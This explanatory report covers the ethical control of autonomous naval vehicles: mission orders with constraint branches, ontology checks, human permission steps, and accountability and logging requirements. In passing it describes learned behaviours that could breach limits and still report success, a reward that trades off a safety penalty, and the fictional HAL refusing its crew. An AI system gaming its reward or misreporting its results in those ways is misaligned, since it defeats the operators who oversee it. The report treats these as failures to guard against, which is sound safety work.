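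In one step of the mission, the automaton is in Goal 1, so γ produces the command to search Area A and τ selects the six constraints. When a boat approaches, the tactical level returns "constraint". The function δ maps Goal 1 and this response to Goal 4, and γ then produces the command to meet the second vehicle.

The automaton extends the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. It replaces the tape with an "external agent", which can be a person, a simulator or a robot. The strategic level treats the reply "constraint" the same way whether an operator typed it or a vehicle's software produced it. People can therefore rehearse the same orders that the robot runs.

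The group's 2012 procedure did not fully meet that ideal. Brutzman and colleagues proposed that a senior specialist approve the orders in a form meant for human testing, and that other specialists then recode them for the robot. One named person would answer for the code at each stage. This makes it clear whom to ask about an error, but each recoding could also introduce one.

The mathematical definition gives "every possible sequence" a precise meaning, so somebody else can check an operator's claim to have rehearsed them all. It does not make a mission ethical, since an order to attack a hospital ship could satisfy it just as well as an order to take a water sample.

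### No loops at the top, and time limits below

Mission orders in this approach cannot contain loops at the strategic level, because a loop would create infinitely many possible sequences and nobody could rehearse them all. For example, if failing to get a sample sent the vehicle back to search Area A again, it could keep searching and failing until its battery ran out.

The rules also forbid goals the vehicle can never reach and goals it can enter but not leave. Under these rules, the example mission can pursue at most five goals before it ends.

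The tactical level needs loops, however. One way to search Area A is to divide it into a grid and explore one cell at a time. The vehicle moves into an unvisited cell and checks for the target. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up to the previous cell and marks the one it just left as an obstacle so that it does not return. It repeats these steps until it finds the target or runs out of cells.

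Mathematicians have shown that this method eventually finishes when the area is limited. But testing it on every possible seabed is impractical, because even a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each either clear or blocked, has 2^100 possible layouts, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Testers can check that the code handles each kind of step correctly, but not that it behaves well in every layout.

The researchers put a time limit on each behaviour. If the search of Area A has not finished when its time runs out, the tactical level reports failure and the strategic level moves on to Area B. The operator does not need to know why the search got stuck, because her orders cover failure for any reason.

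Time limits also limit the length of the whole mission. If the orders allow four hours for each of two searches, one hour for the sample, two for the rendezvous and three for the return, the mission ends within 14 hours. But it can end in "mission abort", which may leave the vehicle many kilometres from anyone who could collect it. The orders therefore also have to specify what the vehicle physically does after an abort, for example whether it surfaces and transmits its position.

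The ban on loops is a drawback for long missions. If a glider repeats the same dive for five years, a list with each dive as a separate goal would be too long to rehearse. Its planners would have to treat the dives as a single tactical behaviour with a time limit or a maximum number of repetitions. The strategic level would then be easy to test completely, but nearly everything the glider did would happen at the tactical level.

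### What happened at sea and what happened in simulation

Sea trials of two AUVs support the proposal by showing that parts of the design work on real vehicles, but the trials did not include ethical constraints.

Phoenix, which the school began building in 1990, was about six feet long and weighed roughly 500 pounds. It ran first in a swimming pool, then in a test tank, where an operator watched it over a network cable, and later in Monterey Bay. Its strategic level followed a fixed series of phases, with no alternative branch if one failed. It also inferred how to carry out the mission from a set of rules and facts, so nobody could list everything it might do. All of its missions in the water succeeded, and the school never lost it at sea.

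Aries was a larger vehicle for open-ocean surveys. The researchers wrote its missions in AVCL and let operators choose different next steps for success and failure. They tried this two-way branching in simulation and in Monterey Bay, before they had thought of a third branch for constraints.

| Part of the design | Phoenix at sea | Aries at sea | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
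| Different branches for success and failure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate branch for ethical constraints | No | No | Yes |

Even the simulations tested some parts more thoroughly than others. In one run that Davis and colleagues presented in 2016, the simulator did not support a rendezvous, so that goal failed and the simulated vehicle took the failure branch home. The run demonstrated the branching well but did not test whether two vehicles could meet.

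The group's later accounts do not report a sea trial of the third branch either. In a 2021 summary, the Naval Postgraduate School said the ideas had been demonstrated in tests and simulation and that it was still preparing for field experiments. The school's undated project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, refers to simulated scenarios and mentions no sea trial.

This matters most for constraints that depend on sensors. Choosing the next goal after receiving the word "constraint" is trivial for a computer, and there is little reason to think it would go wrong at sea. Recognising in time that a small boat will come within 1,000 metres is much harder, and typing the word at a keyboard does not test that ability.

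### A correct plan with a wrong report

The operator chooses what the vehicle reports in a rehearsal, but its sensors and software determine what it reports during the mission. Suppose the vehicle is searching Area A when a wooden boat comes within 600 metres and the sonar misses it. The tactical level reports success, and the vehicle then takes its sample. The vehicle has broken Constraint 6, but its log shows one of the sequences the operator rehearsed and approved.

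Such errors become more likely over many encounters. A vehicle that misses 2% of small boats has about a 64% chance of missing at least one in 50 encounters, assuming that the misses are independent, yet an operator might think it reliable. Rehearsing all 57 sequences perfectly would not change the 64% figure.

The other constraints have similar weaknesses. A submerged AUV estimates its position. If the estimate is off by 100 metres, a vehicle that calculates it is 1,050 metres from a shipping lane could be only 950 metres away. Constraint 5 requires the vehicle to be able to detect vessels within 5,000 metres. The vehicle can check that its sonar has power and returns a signal, but it cannot easily check that the sonar would detect a rowing boat.

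The researchers' third requirement is that people trust each behaviour before it goes into the orders, and their procedure includes simulation and tests on real vehicles. If that trust proves misplaced, they would hold the manufacturer or programmer responsible for the flawed design. They would also refuse to give a mission to a vehicle that cannot detect violations of its constraints. Software can check for this ability before launch.

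This division of labour is fair, but it limits what the commander can answer for. She can explain why the vehicle was in Area A and why it was supposed to leave when a boat approached, but she cannot personally vouch for the sonar. For that, she needs test results for small wooden boats in similar water. If those show that the sonar misses one in 50, she is again responsible for choosing to search a fishing ground.

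In 2012, Brutzman and colleagues accepted that ethical checks in software could not be expected to match a person's judgment. They suggested that even primitive constraints might be better than none, but that only operational experience could show whether they were. In 2016, Davis and colleagues listed constraints that their software could not yet express or test, including the rules for avoiding collisions between ships. They also still needed models of sensor error to address navigational accuracy.

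### Can people check the orders reliably?

Rehearsal also depends on people noticing when the result is wrong, and the group's own work includes an example of how they can miss it.

The 2012 mission had two ethical constraints. If the vehicle could not search Area A ethically, it had to go to Goal 4, the rendezvous. If it could not carry out Goal 3, 4 or 5 ethically, it had to abort the mission. The published code matches the first constraint and sends the vehicle to Goal 4, but in the published test log, the vehicle goes to Goal 3, Area B.

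The researchers reported examining all 19 possible sequences and agreeing that the constraints were correctly included, but the published code allows only 18. The simple two-outcome mission also has 18, but that is a coincidence. The number is 19 only if the vehicle goes to Area B when it cannot search Area A ethically. The most likely explanation is that the researchers tested one version of the orders and published another.

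The mismatch appeared again in the group's 2013 paper, which reprinted the constraints and the log one above the other. It did no harm in a simulation, but at sea a commander could have approved orders to leave for the rendezvous while the vehicle carried orders to continue to Area B. Exhaustive testing would not have prevented this, because the tests covered different orders from the ones she read.

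Software could catch this kind of mistake by comparing every line of the test log with the approved orders and blocking any untested version from loading. That would strengthen the researchers' case, since people are good at judging whether a plan makes sense but tend to overlook a wrong number after reading many logs.

### Situations missing from the orders

Another gap in the two constraints from 2012 is that neither covers Goal 2, taking the sample. In the code, the vehicle aborts the mission if it cannot take the sample ethically. That choice is cautious, but the programmer made it, and an operator who read only the constraints would not know about it.

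The six later constraints have a more serious gap. Constraint 6 requires the vehicle to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels during Goals 1 to 4, but not during the return in Goal 5. It must still be able to detect ships then, but no constraint requires it to avoid them. The planners may have left Goal 5 out because the vehicle has to approach the ship that will recover it. If so, an exception for that one ship would have been safer. The longer list from 2016 instead required the vehicle to stay at least 20 metres deep during the return, although it would presumably have to come up at the end.

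Rehearsal might not expose this gap. An operator testing Goal 5 would type "success", see "mission complete" and move on. The software offers her three replies and would not prompt her to consider what happens if a ferry crosses the route home, so she would have to think of that herself.

The same applies to events unrelated to the mission, such as a boat sinking near Area B. Unless a planner has written an order for such an event, the vehicle will finish its search and report success.

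Mission orders can give the robot a planned response to surprises. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) presents a mission diagram for finding a sailor who has fallen overboard. The diagram includes a final state for any "unexpected problem", in which the robot halts and waits for further orders. This is better than letting it continue with a plan that no longer fits. However, the robot must first recognise that something unexpected has happened, and halting is not always safe, as the Lake Erie collision showed.

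A planner can never prove that her list of situations is complete, but she can ask fishermen, pilots and rescue coordinators what happens in the area and record what she considered. If the vehicle later meets something they all missed, she has a much better claim that it was unforeseeable than a planner who asked nobody.

### Who answers for which mistake?

Although the researchers want a specific person to be responsible, their procedure makes different people responsible for different mistakes. In the 2012 version, the senior specialist who approves the mission orders could be the only person legally accountable for errors in them, while others are responsible for the lower-level code. Their 2017 position paper also gives one person legal and moral responsibility for defining the mission correctly.

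Suppose the vehicle is returning home and strikes a fishing boat. If the orders set no minimum distance from other vessels during Goal 5, the specialist who approved them has to explain why. If the approved orders set a minimum distance but a programmer left it out while recoding them, the programmer and whoever checked the code should answer for the omission. If the orders and code were correct but the sonar missed the boat, the people who declared the sonar fit for this mission have to explain the failure.

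This is more useful than making the commander answerable for everything, because it directs investigators to a particular decision. "Solely" is too strong, however. A specialist may have approved the orders using an out-of-date chart supplied by her employer, or approved them within an hour because a senior officer wanted to launch before the tide turned. Others then share responsibility for an error in the orders, even if only she signed them.

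The procedure also works only if investigators can establish what the vehicle reported. The approved orders are easy to keep ashore, but the replies that determined which branch the vehicle followed are usually in its own log.

### Machines that reason or learn

Davis and colleagues want to keep artificial intelligence out of the strategic level. They call the danger the "HAL effect", after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an order from its crew. They argue that people cannot predict what a robot will do if it reasons from general principles. Anyone who approved its mission would then be accepting responsibility for decisions they had never seen.

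Phoenix worked out its missions from rules and facts. The missions succeeded, but the researchers later considered this approach a serious limitation because they could not test beforehand every course a mission might take. A contradiction among the rules could have led to a plan that nobody intended.

They also cite Gödel's work on the limits of formal mathematics, but this takes the argument too far. Gödel's result concerns systems powerful enough to express arithmetic. A planner that chooses among a limited number of actions and states can be much simpler, and engineers can sometimes prove that it will never enter a forbidden state. The practical objection is stronger, because a commander can quickly read a table with 15 entries but may not be able to foresee what follows from 200 interacting rules.

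Below the strategic level, the researchers would accept even experimental AI for an individual behaviour, such as searching an area, because the strategic level has an order for what to do if the behaviour succeeds, fails or is about to cause a violation. If a learned search behaves oddly and runs out of time, the vehicle moves on.

That reply covers only behaviours that fail openly, not those that cause harm and then report success. For example, a learned search might find targets faster by passing close to fishing nets, which the six constraints do not mention. The strategic level would receive the reply "success" and continue. Separate software that does not learn could help by monitoring the constraints and stopping the learned behaviour if it breaches them. But that software can enforce only the limits that somebody has written, and it needs sensors that can detect a breach.

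### A system that takes orders in ordinary language

The ship-inspection system that Caissutti and colleagues described in 2025 uses machine learning and language models where the Naval Postgraduate School group would be wary of them. A language model turns the operator's typed goal into tasks, and a learned policy keeps a second, simulated AUV in formation. Between the two, a mission manager will organise the tasks as a behaviour tree, a branching plan made of small reusable parts that people can inspect and change.

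The mission manager, the part closest to the Rational Behavior Model, was unfinished. For the trial, the researchers set up the mission phases by hand and gave the simulated AUV ideal, noise-free sensors. The trial shows that the parts can work together in a simple setting, but it does not show that a commander could rely on them.

The system is also intended for a different use. Caissutti and colleagues want the operator to be able to intervene at every level while the vehicles work, whereas the Naval Postgraduate School group's mission orders are for vehicles that nobody can contact. Comparing the 2025 system with the three requirements shows what would have to change before it could operate out of contact.

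An operator who makes the request "inspect the port side of the hull", one of the examples from the trial, understands her request but not necessarily the mission. The request doesn't specify how close the AUV may come to the hull, what it should do about a diver or when it should give up. The language model or the software below it has to fill in these details.

The translation also comes between the operator and the robot, which consistent clarity is meant to prevent. Caissutti and colleagues recognize that language models can invent things and lack a reliable connection to live sensor data, and they use the model as an interface rather than to make decisions. This reduces the risk, but the model could still mistranslate a task and give the robot a wrong order. A fairly simple solution would be to show the operator the complete structured tasks, with every limit and branch, and lock them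 once she has rehearsed and approved them, so that the model cannot change them afterward.

The learned behaviour is harder to reconcile with the requirement for trusted behaviours. The second AUV learned through reinforcement learning, in which software learns to maximise a numerical reward. Its reward rose when it kept its place in the formation and kept the inspection point in view, and fell when it came too close to the hull, an obstacle or the leading AUV. This penalty discourages coming too close but does not prohibit it. If keeping the point in view added 5 to the reward and coming too close subtracted 3, the software could learn to come too close. Under an ethical constraint, coming too close would end the goal, regardless of the reward.

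A much larger penalty would make such behaviour less likely, but testers could still sample only some of the situations the AUV might meet. If a commander had to send the AUV out of contact, a fixed minimum distance enforced by separate software would serve her better. She could understand that limit and test that software, even if nobody could fully explain how the AUV had learned to follow its leader.

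## Can mission orders be checked for ethical gaps before launch?

Software can find some gaps in a robot's mission orders before launch, such as a goal with no instruction for what to do when the vehicle is about to break a limit. But it finds only the kinds of gaps that someone has written a rule or a question to detect. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School wrote one such set of rules, the Mission Execution Ontology. As published, these rules would accept a mission with no ethical constraints.

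### A vocabulary with rules

In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing in a field and the ways they can be related. The Naval Postgraduate School's ontology has seven kinds: mission, goal, constraint, intended outcome, end condition, vehicle and vehicle feature (a capability such as sonar). A goal's end condition is success, failure or exception. An exception means the vehicle stopped because a constraint was not satisfied.

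Planners write the orders in AVCL, the group's command language, and software converts them into three-part statements such as "Goal 1, has next goal on failure, Goal 3". A program called a reasoner then checks these statements against the rules. The rules are written in description logic, which deliberately limits what can be expressed so that a reasoner can always determine whether the statements contradict the rules.

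Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, gives this rule for the start of a mission:

Mission ⊑ ∀startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith.Goal

The symbol ⊑ means that every mission fits the description on the right. That description has two parts, joined by ⊓ ("and"). A mission can start only with a goal (∀), and it starts with exactly one goal (=1). If a planner mistakenly enters the constraint "stay 1,000 metres from other vessels" as the start of a mission, the reasoner reports a contradiction, because nothing in the ontology can be both a goal and a constraint.

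When the Naval Postgraduate School ran a reasoner on one of its own missions, a defence against pirates, it found two goals that broke the rule that a goal cannot be its own next step. The developers noted that their automated offline check was not finding every problem. A likely reason is that the tool answers queries but does not apply the ontology's rules by itself.

The published rules still allow longer loops, such as an order that sends a vehicle from Goal 1 to Goal 2 and back to Goal 1. The developers wanted to forbid any goal from eventually leading back to itself, but reasoners cannot handle the combination of logical properties that this requires.

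### Why missing orders can pass

In this invented mission, an AUV searches a fishing ground for a lost instrument:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the fishing ground | Goal 2 | Goal 2 | Missing | Stay 1,000 metres from vessels |
| 2. Return to the ship | Goal 3 | Goal 3 | Goal 3 | None |
| 3. Halt and wait for pickup | Mission ends | Mission ends | Mission ends | None |

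If a fishing boat approaches during the search, the AUV has to stop searching but has no order for what to do next. A reasoner would not report this gap as an error. Description logic makes an "open-world" assumption, which means that a statement missing from the file might still be true, so the reasoner treats the missing branch as unknown rather than absent.

The developers built the ontology with web standards, and this assumption makes sense for the web, where no single page contains all the facts. It is a poor fit for mission orders, because an AUV out of contact has only the orders that people gave it.

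The rule about branches is also weak because it joins the success, failure and exception branches with "or". A goal with only a success branch could therefore satisfy it, even if the software assumed that unstated branches do not exist. Counting goals is also unreliable. If an order names two starting goals, a reasoner may conclude that both names refer to the same goal unless the file states that they are different.

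A query avoids these problems because it searches only what is in the file. This one, in the query language SPARQL, finds goals with no next step after an exception:

```
SELECT ?goal WHERE {
  ?goal a meo:Goal .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal meo:hasNextGoalOnException ?next }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal meo:isTerminalGoal true }
}
```

The last condition leaves out goals that the planner has marked as the end of the mission. For the fishing-ground mission, the query returns Goal 1, so the order fails the check and the planner has to add the missing branch.

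One of the Naval Postgraduate School's queries only lists each goal with its branches, so a person has to decide whether anything is wrong. That is easy with three goals, but the pirate mission has more than 40 numbered steps.

Someone also has to know what to look for. The ontology's description of a mission mentions "one or more" constraints, but its formal rule permits zero. A query for goals without constraints would find Goal 2 in the fishing-ground mission. In the group's search-and-sample mission, the vehicle had to keep its distance from ships during every goal except the return. The same query would have missed that gap because the return had three other constraints.

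To catch that gap, planners would need a rule requiring every goal that involves moving the vehicle to include a minimum distance from other vessels. Someone must notice the danger before writing the rule, but software could then apply it to every later mission.

A passed check therefore proves only that the orders are well formed and contain the items the rules require. The rules themselves may still be morally inadequate. For example, a minimum distance of 10 metres would pass as easily as one of 1,000. The sonar may also fail to detect a boat, and the commander may not have understood the orders she approved.

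### Can the vehicle detect its own limits?

The most useful check would compare the mission's requirements with the vehicle's capabilities. Under two rules Brutzman lists, a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint and accomplish every goal. He marks both rules as impossible to express in description logic, but a separate program could make the comparison by looking up each constraint and searching for a vehicle feature that can measure it.

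The Naval Postgraduate School's published file has an error that interferes with this. One rule classifies anything a vehicle feature can measure as an end condition, while another classifies anything a vehicle can identify using its features as a constraint, but the file does not allow anything to be both. If a planner recorded that an AUV's sonar could measure the 1,000-metre constraint, a reasoner would report a contradiction even though nothing was wrong with the orders.

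This looks like an easily fixed editing mistake, since a comment beside the first rule still refers to constraints. But a reasoner would have revealed it as soon as anyone described a vehicle in this way, which suggests the developers had not checked this version of the rules with a detailed vehicle description.

In their 2017 position paper, Brutzman and colleagues claimed that the ontology gives "strong assurances" that specific vehicles can fully execute a mission. The published rules do not support a claim that strong. Even corrected rules would only compare entries in a file. The entry "sonar can measure distance to vessels" would satisfy them whether the sonar missed 2% of small boats or 50%.

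### The 2020 method and its four missions

The Naval Postgraduate School's 2020 report, which it wrote with the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, describes a method with three steps:

1. Express the orders formally. Planners draw the mission as a diagram of phases and decisions, write it in AVCL and convert it into the ontology's terms.
2. Test the orders for logical coherence, using a reasoner and queries.
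3. Run the mission in a simulator and watch what the vehicle does.

Planners revise the orders and repeat the steps until they are satisfied. As they work through missions, they also find where the vocabulary is inadequate. For instance, AVCL's "sample environment" goal was meant for tasks such as collecting water samples, and the researchers found it awkward for telling a vehicle to scan for ships.

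They developed the method on four naval missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | What the robot does | What the mission was meant to test | What the developers reported learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor Overboard | Finds and follows a person in the water near the ship | Branching after success, failure and exception | Diagrams work best when phases run in time order |
| Lifeboat Tracking | Finds and follows a lifeboat over the horizon | Repeated tasks at long distance and over a long time | Several constraints can apply together but need careful thought |
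| Pirate Boats Attack | Defends a merchant ship from pirates | Possible loss of communications and gradual escalation to lethal force | Repetition is necessary, and human checkpoints help prevent deadlock |
| Hospital Ship Decoy | Responds to false threat signals from a friendly hospital ship | Deception by an enemy | An automatic counterattack would hit the wrong ship |

These are mostly lessons about how to write orders. The report gives no success rates, no count of the errors each step found, and no comparison with ordinary planning.

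The report is also inconsistent about how much the researchers had finished. It claims that completing the four missions demonstrates "logical soundness and human comprehensibility", but elsewhere says that demonstrations of the method are "now needed for all missions". Brutzman's conference slides from September 2020 describe the queries for testing missions as in progress.

The claim about comprehensibility has the least support. The researchers do not report an experiment in which naval officers read the orders and predicted what the robot would do. Such a test would need fairly few resources, and it would address the requirement that the commander's responsibility depends on most.

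The lifeboat and pirate missions are harder to test than the group's earlier missions, which had no loops, so a person could rehearse every possible sequence. The newer missions repeat tasks, such as tracking a lifeboat, until conditions change. The Naval Postgraduate School insists that every repeated task have a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of repetitions, a time limit or low power. But it leaves expressing all these conditions precisely in AVCL, and automating exhaustive tests of every mission, to future research.

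### Sailor Overboard

The simplest of the four missions sends an uncrewed aircraft or boat to help when somebody falls off a ship. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, divide it into eight phases, of which the last three are endings:

1. Launch the vehicle.
2. Go directly to the sailor's best known position.
3. Search for the sailor and mark the position, if it is unknown or contact is intermittent.
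4. Track the sailor until safe, without interfering with the rescue.
5. Go to the place where the ship will recover the vehicle.
6. Success: halt and prepare for recovery.
7. Failure: if the vehicle cannot operate, halt and deploy a recovery beacon.
8. Exception: after an unexpected problem, halt and await further orders.

The crew rescue the sailor themselves, following their usual emergency procedure. The robot keeps the sailor in sight, and rescuers can speak to the sailor through its loudspeaker. Because the robot is close to the ship, a supervisor can take manual control of it or order it to stand off.

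The researchers had an operator rehearse this mission by typing in the outcomes, so the rehearsal did not test whether a camera can tell a person's head from a wave.

The three endings may leave an ethical gap. As the diagram describes them, they all concern the vehicle, and none requires it to tell the ship where it last saw the sailor. An earlier version of the mission, from August 2019, included a step to log and report all search information. The crew might quickly notice that a nearby robot had failed, but in the dark even a short delay could matter. The eight-phase order is still well formed, so the ontology's rules would not reveal the omission.

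The endings also show why developers cannot simply make the reasoner assume that anything missing from the file does not exist. The Naval Postgraduate School's conversion software reports that phases 6, 7 and 8 have no next step, and correctly labels this as information, not an error. But the ontology counts all three as goals and requires every goal to have at least one next goal. A reasoner accepts them only because a next goal might exist outside the file. If it assumed that no such goal existed, it would reject three sensible endings, so the developers would first have to write a separate rule for goals that end a mission.

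### Permission to counterattack

In the hospital ship scenario, opponents make a friendly hospital ship appear to be a threat. In one version of the orders, the robots automatically attack the ship. The Naval Postgraduate School calls the result a war crime.

In the other version, the robots must try to identify the ship, and a person must then confirm any counterattack. If the person does not authorise lethal force, the robots do not attack the hospital ship, and the defending forces search for the intruders instead. No reply should have the same result as a refusal, because either way nobody has given the permission the orders require.

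The comparison illustrates well why the permission step matters, but it is not an experiment. The researchers wrote one set of orders without safeguards and another with them, and what they wrote determined the outcomes. A real commander might see the same false signals as the robots and approve the attack. The logic check would not flag this, because the orders required permission and the commander gave it.

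A small drafting mistake could also undo the safeguard. Brutzman and McGhee's diagrams for the lifeboat and pirate missions include default rules for missing branches. If a planner does not define what happens after a goal fails, the vehicle does the same as after success. That is harmless if the goal is to send a routine report. But if the goal is to obtain permission to attack, failure means that the commander refused, and the default would make the robots attack anyway.

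The published hospital ship orders avoid this because they include a separate branch for refusal. But the default is dangerous for any goal that involves asking permission, so planners should have to fill in the branches for those goals themselves. If software filled in the default before the check, a query for missing branches would not detect the ones planners had left out.

The Naval Postgraduate School also allows people to authorise critical steps in advance, and mentions "time-outs for delegation" as one way to write rules of engagement into orders. Advance permission may be reasonable for a narrow, well-understood task. But a planner could also write an order that lets the robot attack if the commander does not reply within five minutes. Even if that order included every branch, the robot could treat silence caused by a broken radio as permission to attack.

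Software could trace what follows a refusal, an exception or a timeout at every permission step, and reject the mission order if any of these paths leads to an attack without a new approval. Pre-launch checking could probably do the most good here, because people can easily overlook one wrong branch among 40 steps and the harm could be severe.

### Evidence from the developers

All of these results come from the people who developed the method, and Raytheon funded the 2020 project. The developers chose the missions, wrote the rules and judged the results themselves, though they had good reasons to look for errors and published some of the ones they found. Brutzman states that the school publishes all its work on the project as open source, so outsiders could repeat the logical checks.

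A more convincing test would use orders from planners who had no part in writing the rules. An independent team could add known faults to some of these orders, such as a missing refusal branch or a return leg with no minimum distance, and count how many the software and a group of naval officers each found. The team should also count false alarms, since planners who see too many will start to ignore alarms.

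The 2020 report recommends sending its findings to the US Navy office that manages uncrewed maritime systems. It also recommends that the Navy set up a process for qualifying robots for missions. These recommendations are not evidence that the Navy uses the method.

The report also proposes digital signatures for approved orders, so that a vehicle can verify who issued them and that nobody has changed them. Signatures would help with a problem in the group's earlier work, where the published orders and the test log did not match. They could also protect a commander if an enemy captured her vehicle and gave it new orders, because investigators could show that she had not signed them. The researchers thought the technique was feasible but left tests with robots for later work.

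After the 2020 report, one Naval Postgraduate School draft of the vocabulary had an entry for what people should consider before an operation so that legal accountability stays continuous, but a revision deleted the entry. Such an entry could remind planners to record who approved a mission and on what evidence. A reasoner could check that the orders name an approver, but not whether that person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

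## What must the vehicle and its operating organisation be designed to do?

A person can fairly be held accountable for harm a robot causes while she is not watching it if she had the authority to change or refuse its mission, knew its limits and had a real opportunity to prevent the harm. Investigators also need evidence of what she and everyone else did. Each of these conditions affects how the vehicle, the organisation that runs it, or both must be designed.

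The MASS Code contains several of the requirements below, though only as recommendations for large cargo ships. Others, such as permissions that expire, go beyond it. A company could claim to meet nearly all the requirements by writing a policy, so the last column gives a test that a badly run operation would fail.

| Requirement | Condition it serves | Mechanism | Test that could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
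| One accountable person at each moment | Authority | Command passes only when the next person accepts it | Pick 20 random minutes from last month. Fails if any has no commander, or two |
| Freedom to refuse a mission | Authority | Launch needs her approval, and any override names whoever ordered it | Submit a plan that breaks a limit, with a tight deadline. Fails if it launches |
| Known limits | Knowledge | Test results for each sensor in similar conditions | Ask the approver how often the sonar misses wooden boats. Fails if she does not know |
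| A recognisable operational envelope | Opportunity | Limits that the vehicle can measure, with a margin | Simulate fog or block a sensor. Fails if the vehicle carries on |
| Suitable fallback states | Opportunity | A response chosen for each area | Cut the link at random points in simulation. Fails if the vehicle stops in a shipping lane |
| Permissions that expire | Opportunity | An end time and a boundary for each risky task | Withhold renewal. Fails if the task continues |
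| Time to take over | Opportunity | Early alerts and a limit on ships per operator | Run an unannounced drill. Fails if she acts too late |
| Controlled updates | Knowledge, evidence | The vehicle runs only the approved version | Load another version. Fails if the mission starts |
| A complete, protected record | Evidence | Synchronised logs, with copies ashore | Have outsiders reconstruct an hour from the log. Fails if they cannot |
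| Independent investigation | Evidence | Investigators who do not report to the operating manager | Request records without that manager's consent. Fails if they do not arrive |

### Recognising the edge of the operational envelope

The operational envelope is the stated conditions and limits within which a vessel may operate. Under paragraph 8.3 of the Code, it should cover the area, weather, traffic, communications coverage and division of work between people and software, and allow for foreseeable faults. In an annex, IMO suggests limits such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

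A limit is useful only if the vessel detects that it is approaching the limit in time to respond. Suppose a USV can work safely in waves of up to 2.5 metres and needs three hours to reach shelter. If the waves are growing by 0.3 metres an hour, it has to head for shelter when they reach 1.6 metres.

Traffic limits are harder to apply. If the limit is five vessels within six miles and the radar misses three of the seven present, the software counts four and lets the vehicle continue. The company should therefore prefer limits that the vehicle can measure reliably. Somebody ashore has to check the others, for instance by finding out when the fishing fleet will be at sea.

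Under the Code, each autonomous system should detect whether it is within its "operational design domain", the range of conditions it was designed for. The Code contains no equally direct provision for the ship as a whole, although a ship cannot respond to leaving its envelope unless somebody or something notices. Every system can be within its own limits while the ship is outside its envelope. For example, a camera may work in glare and a radar in rain, but both may miss a small boat when glare and rain occur together.

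People can also bypass an envelope by changing its limits. The survey USV in CHIRP's report capsized after commercial pressure kept it at sea beyond its planned limits. The software should accept a wider limit only from the person accountable for the mission and should record their reason.

### A fallback state for each kind of water

Under paragraph 8.4 of the Code, a ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance. The company should assess the risks of this state and be able to test it, and the ship should notify the crew or remote operators when the state begins. If the fallback also fails, paragraph 8.5 calls for a contingency plan, which might involve a tug or a coastguard warning to other ships.

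Stopping is the obvious fallback, but it is safe only in some places:

- In open ocean, a USV can usually stop, show the correct lights and report its position.
- In a shipping lane, it should normally keep moving with the traffic until it can leave. The COLREGs tell vessels to avoid anchoring in traffic separation schemes as far as practicable.
- In shallow water with a failed engine, it may have to anchor to avoid drifting ashore. The Code expects anchors to work without anyone aboard during a fallback.
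- Below a fishing fleet, an AUV should move to quieter water before it surfaces.
- Under ice, an AUV cannot surface at all and should retrace its route to open water.

The right fallback also depends on what has failed. A ship that has lost its radar cannot safely find its own way out of a busy lane. This supports the Code's suggestion that some ships always have more than one independent fallback available, and fallbacks that rely on the same radar are not independent.

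The person who approves the mission still has to understand all these responses first. One practical method is to divide the chart into zones, each with one main fallback, so that she can check the whole route in a few minutes. This also suits constrained mission orders, which work best when a person can review every branch.

### Lost links and permissions that expire

IMO recommends that companies monitor the ship's connection and prepare measures for when it fails, including a fallback state. The same applies if an intruder compromises the remote operations centre. The ship should then shut out that centre until a secure location can take control. The Code leaves the timing to the company.

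Under a workable rule for a USV, the centre might send it a short signal every ten seconds. If three in a row fail to arrive, the USV treats the link as lost. By then, at 12 knots, it has travelled about 185 metres. It slows down and warns nearby ships, and after two minutes it enters the fallback for its zone. When the link returns, the USV should wait until the connection has been stable for a minute, send its current state and let the operator accept control. Otherwise a weak link could make it switch repeatedly between two plans.

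An AUV needs a different rule because it is routinely out of contact. Its orders can set contact times and specify what it does after missing, say, two.

Commands should expire as well. If an operator orders a turn to starboard and the satellite network delivers the order two minutes late, the turn could put the vessel in front of a ferry. If the command expired after ten seconds, the vessel would discard it and notify the operator.

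Permissions for risky tasks can work in the same way. An operator might allow a USV to survey a fishing ground until 04:00, when the fleet returns. If the USV needs 20 minutes to leave, it should start leaving at 03:40 unless she renews the permission. This differs from an order to attack if nobody replies, because the operator's silence ends the permission instead of granting it. Only permissions for optional tasks should expire this way, since the vessel must always avoid collisions.

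### What the record should contain

Paragraph 9.10 of the Code asks for enough detail to restore "a complete record" of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. It does not list the data, so a company has to work out what an investigator would need:

- Orders: the exact file that somebody approved, with her name, the time and every later change.
- Software: the version and settings of each program.
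- Sensor inputs: what the software received as well as what it concluded. From the entry "no boats detected", nobody can tell whether the radar missed a boat or the software dismissed its echo.
- Constraint status: whether the vehicle was meeting each limit, breaking it or unable to tell. A sonar with no power also detects no boats.
- Handovers: who held command and who had the controls.
- Human commands: when the operator sent each one, when the vehicle received it and what it did, along with the alerts and images on her screen.

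Some autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) already record some of what happens when they load their settings. A log from MBARI (2025), a marine research institute in California, records to the millisecond when an AUV's software opened its settings files for the battery, the sensors and the vehicle. Less than a second after the first of these entries, the software reported a fault and ignored some "configuration overrides", settings that replace the normal ones. This may have been harmless, but if one of those settings had been a minimum distance from boats, an operator could have believed the vehicle was applying that limit when it was not.

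Each reading also needs the time it was taken. The log that Rutgers (2026) published from a glider's surfacing in June 2026 contained a battery reading four seconds old, a leak-detector reading 12 minutes old and an estimate of the current more than 14 minutes old. It listed the age of the glider's last waypoint as 10^308 seconds, which can only be a placeholder. An investigator who treated all these values as current would misunderstand the glider's condition.

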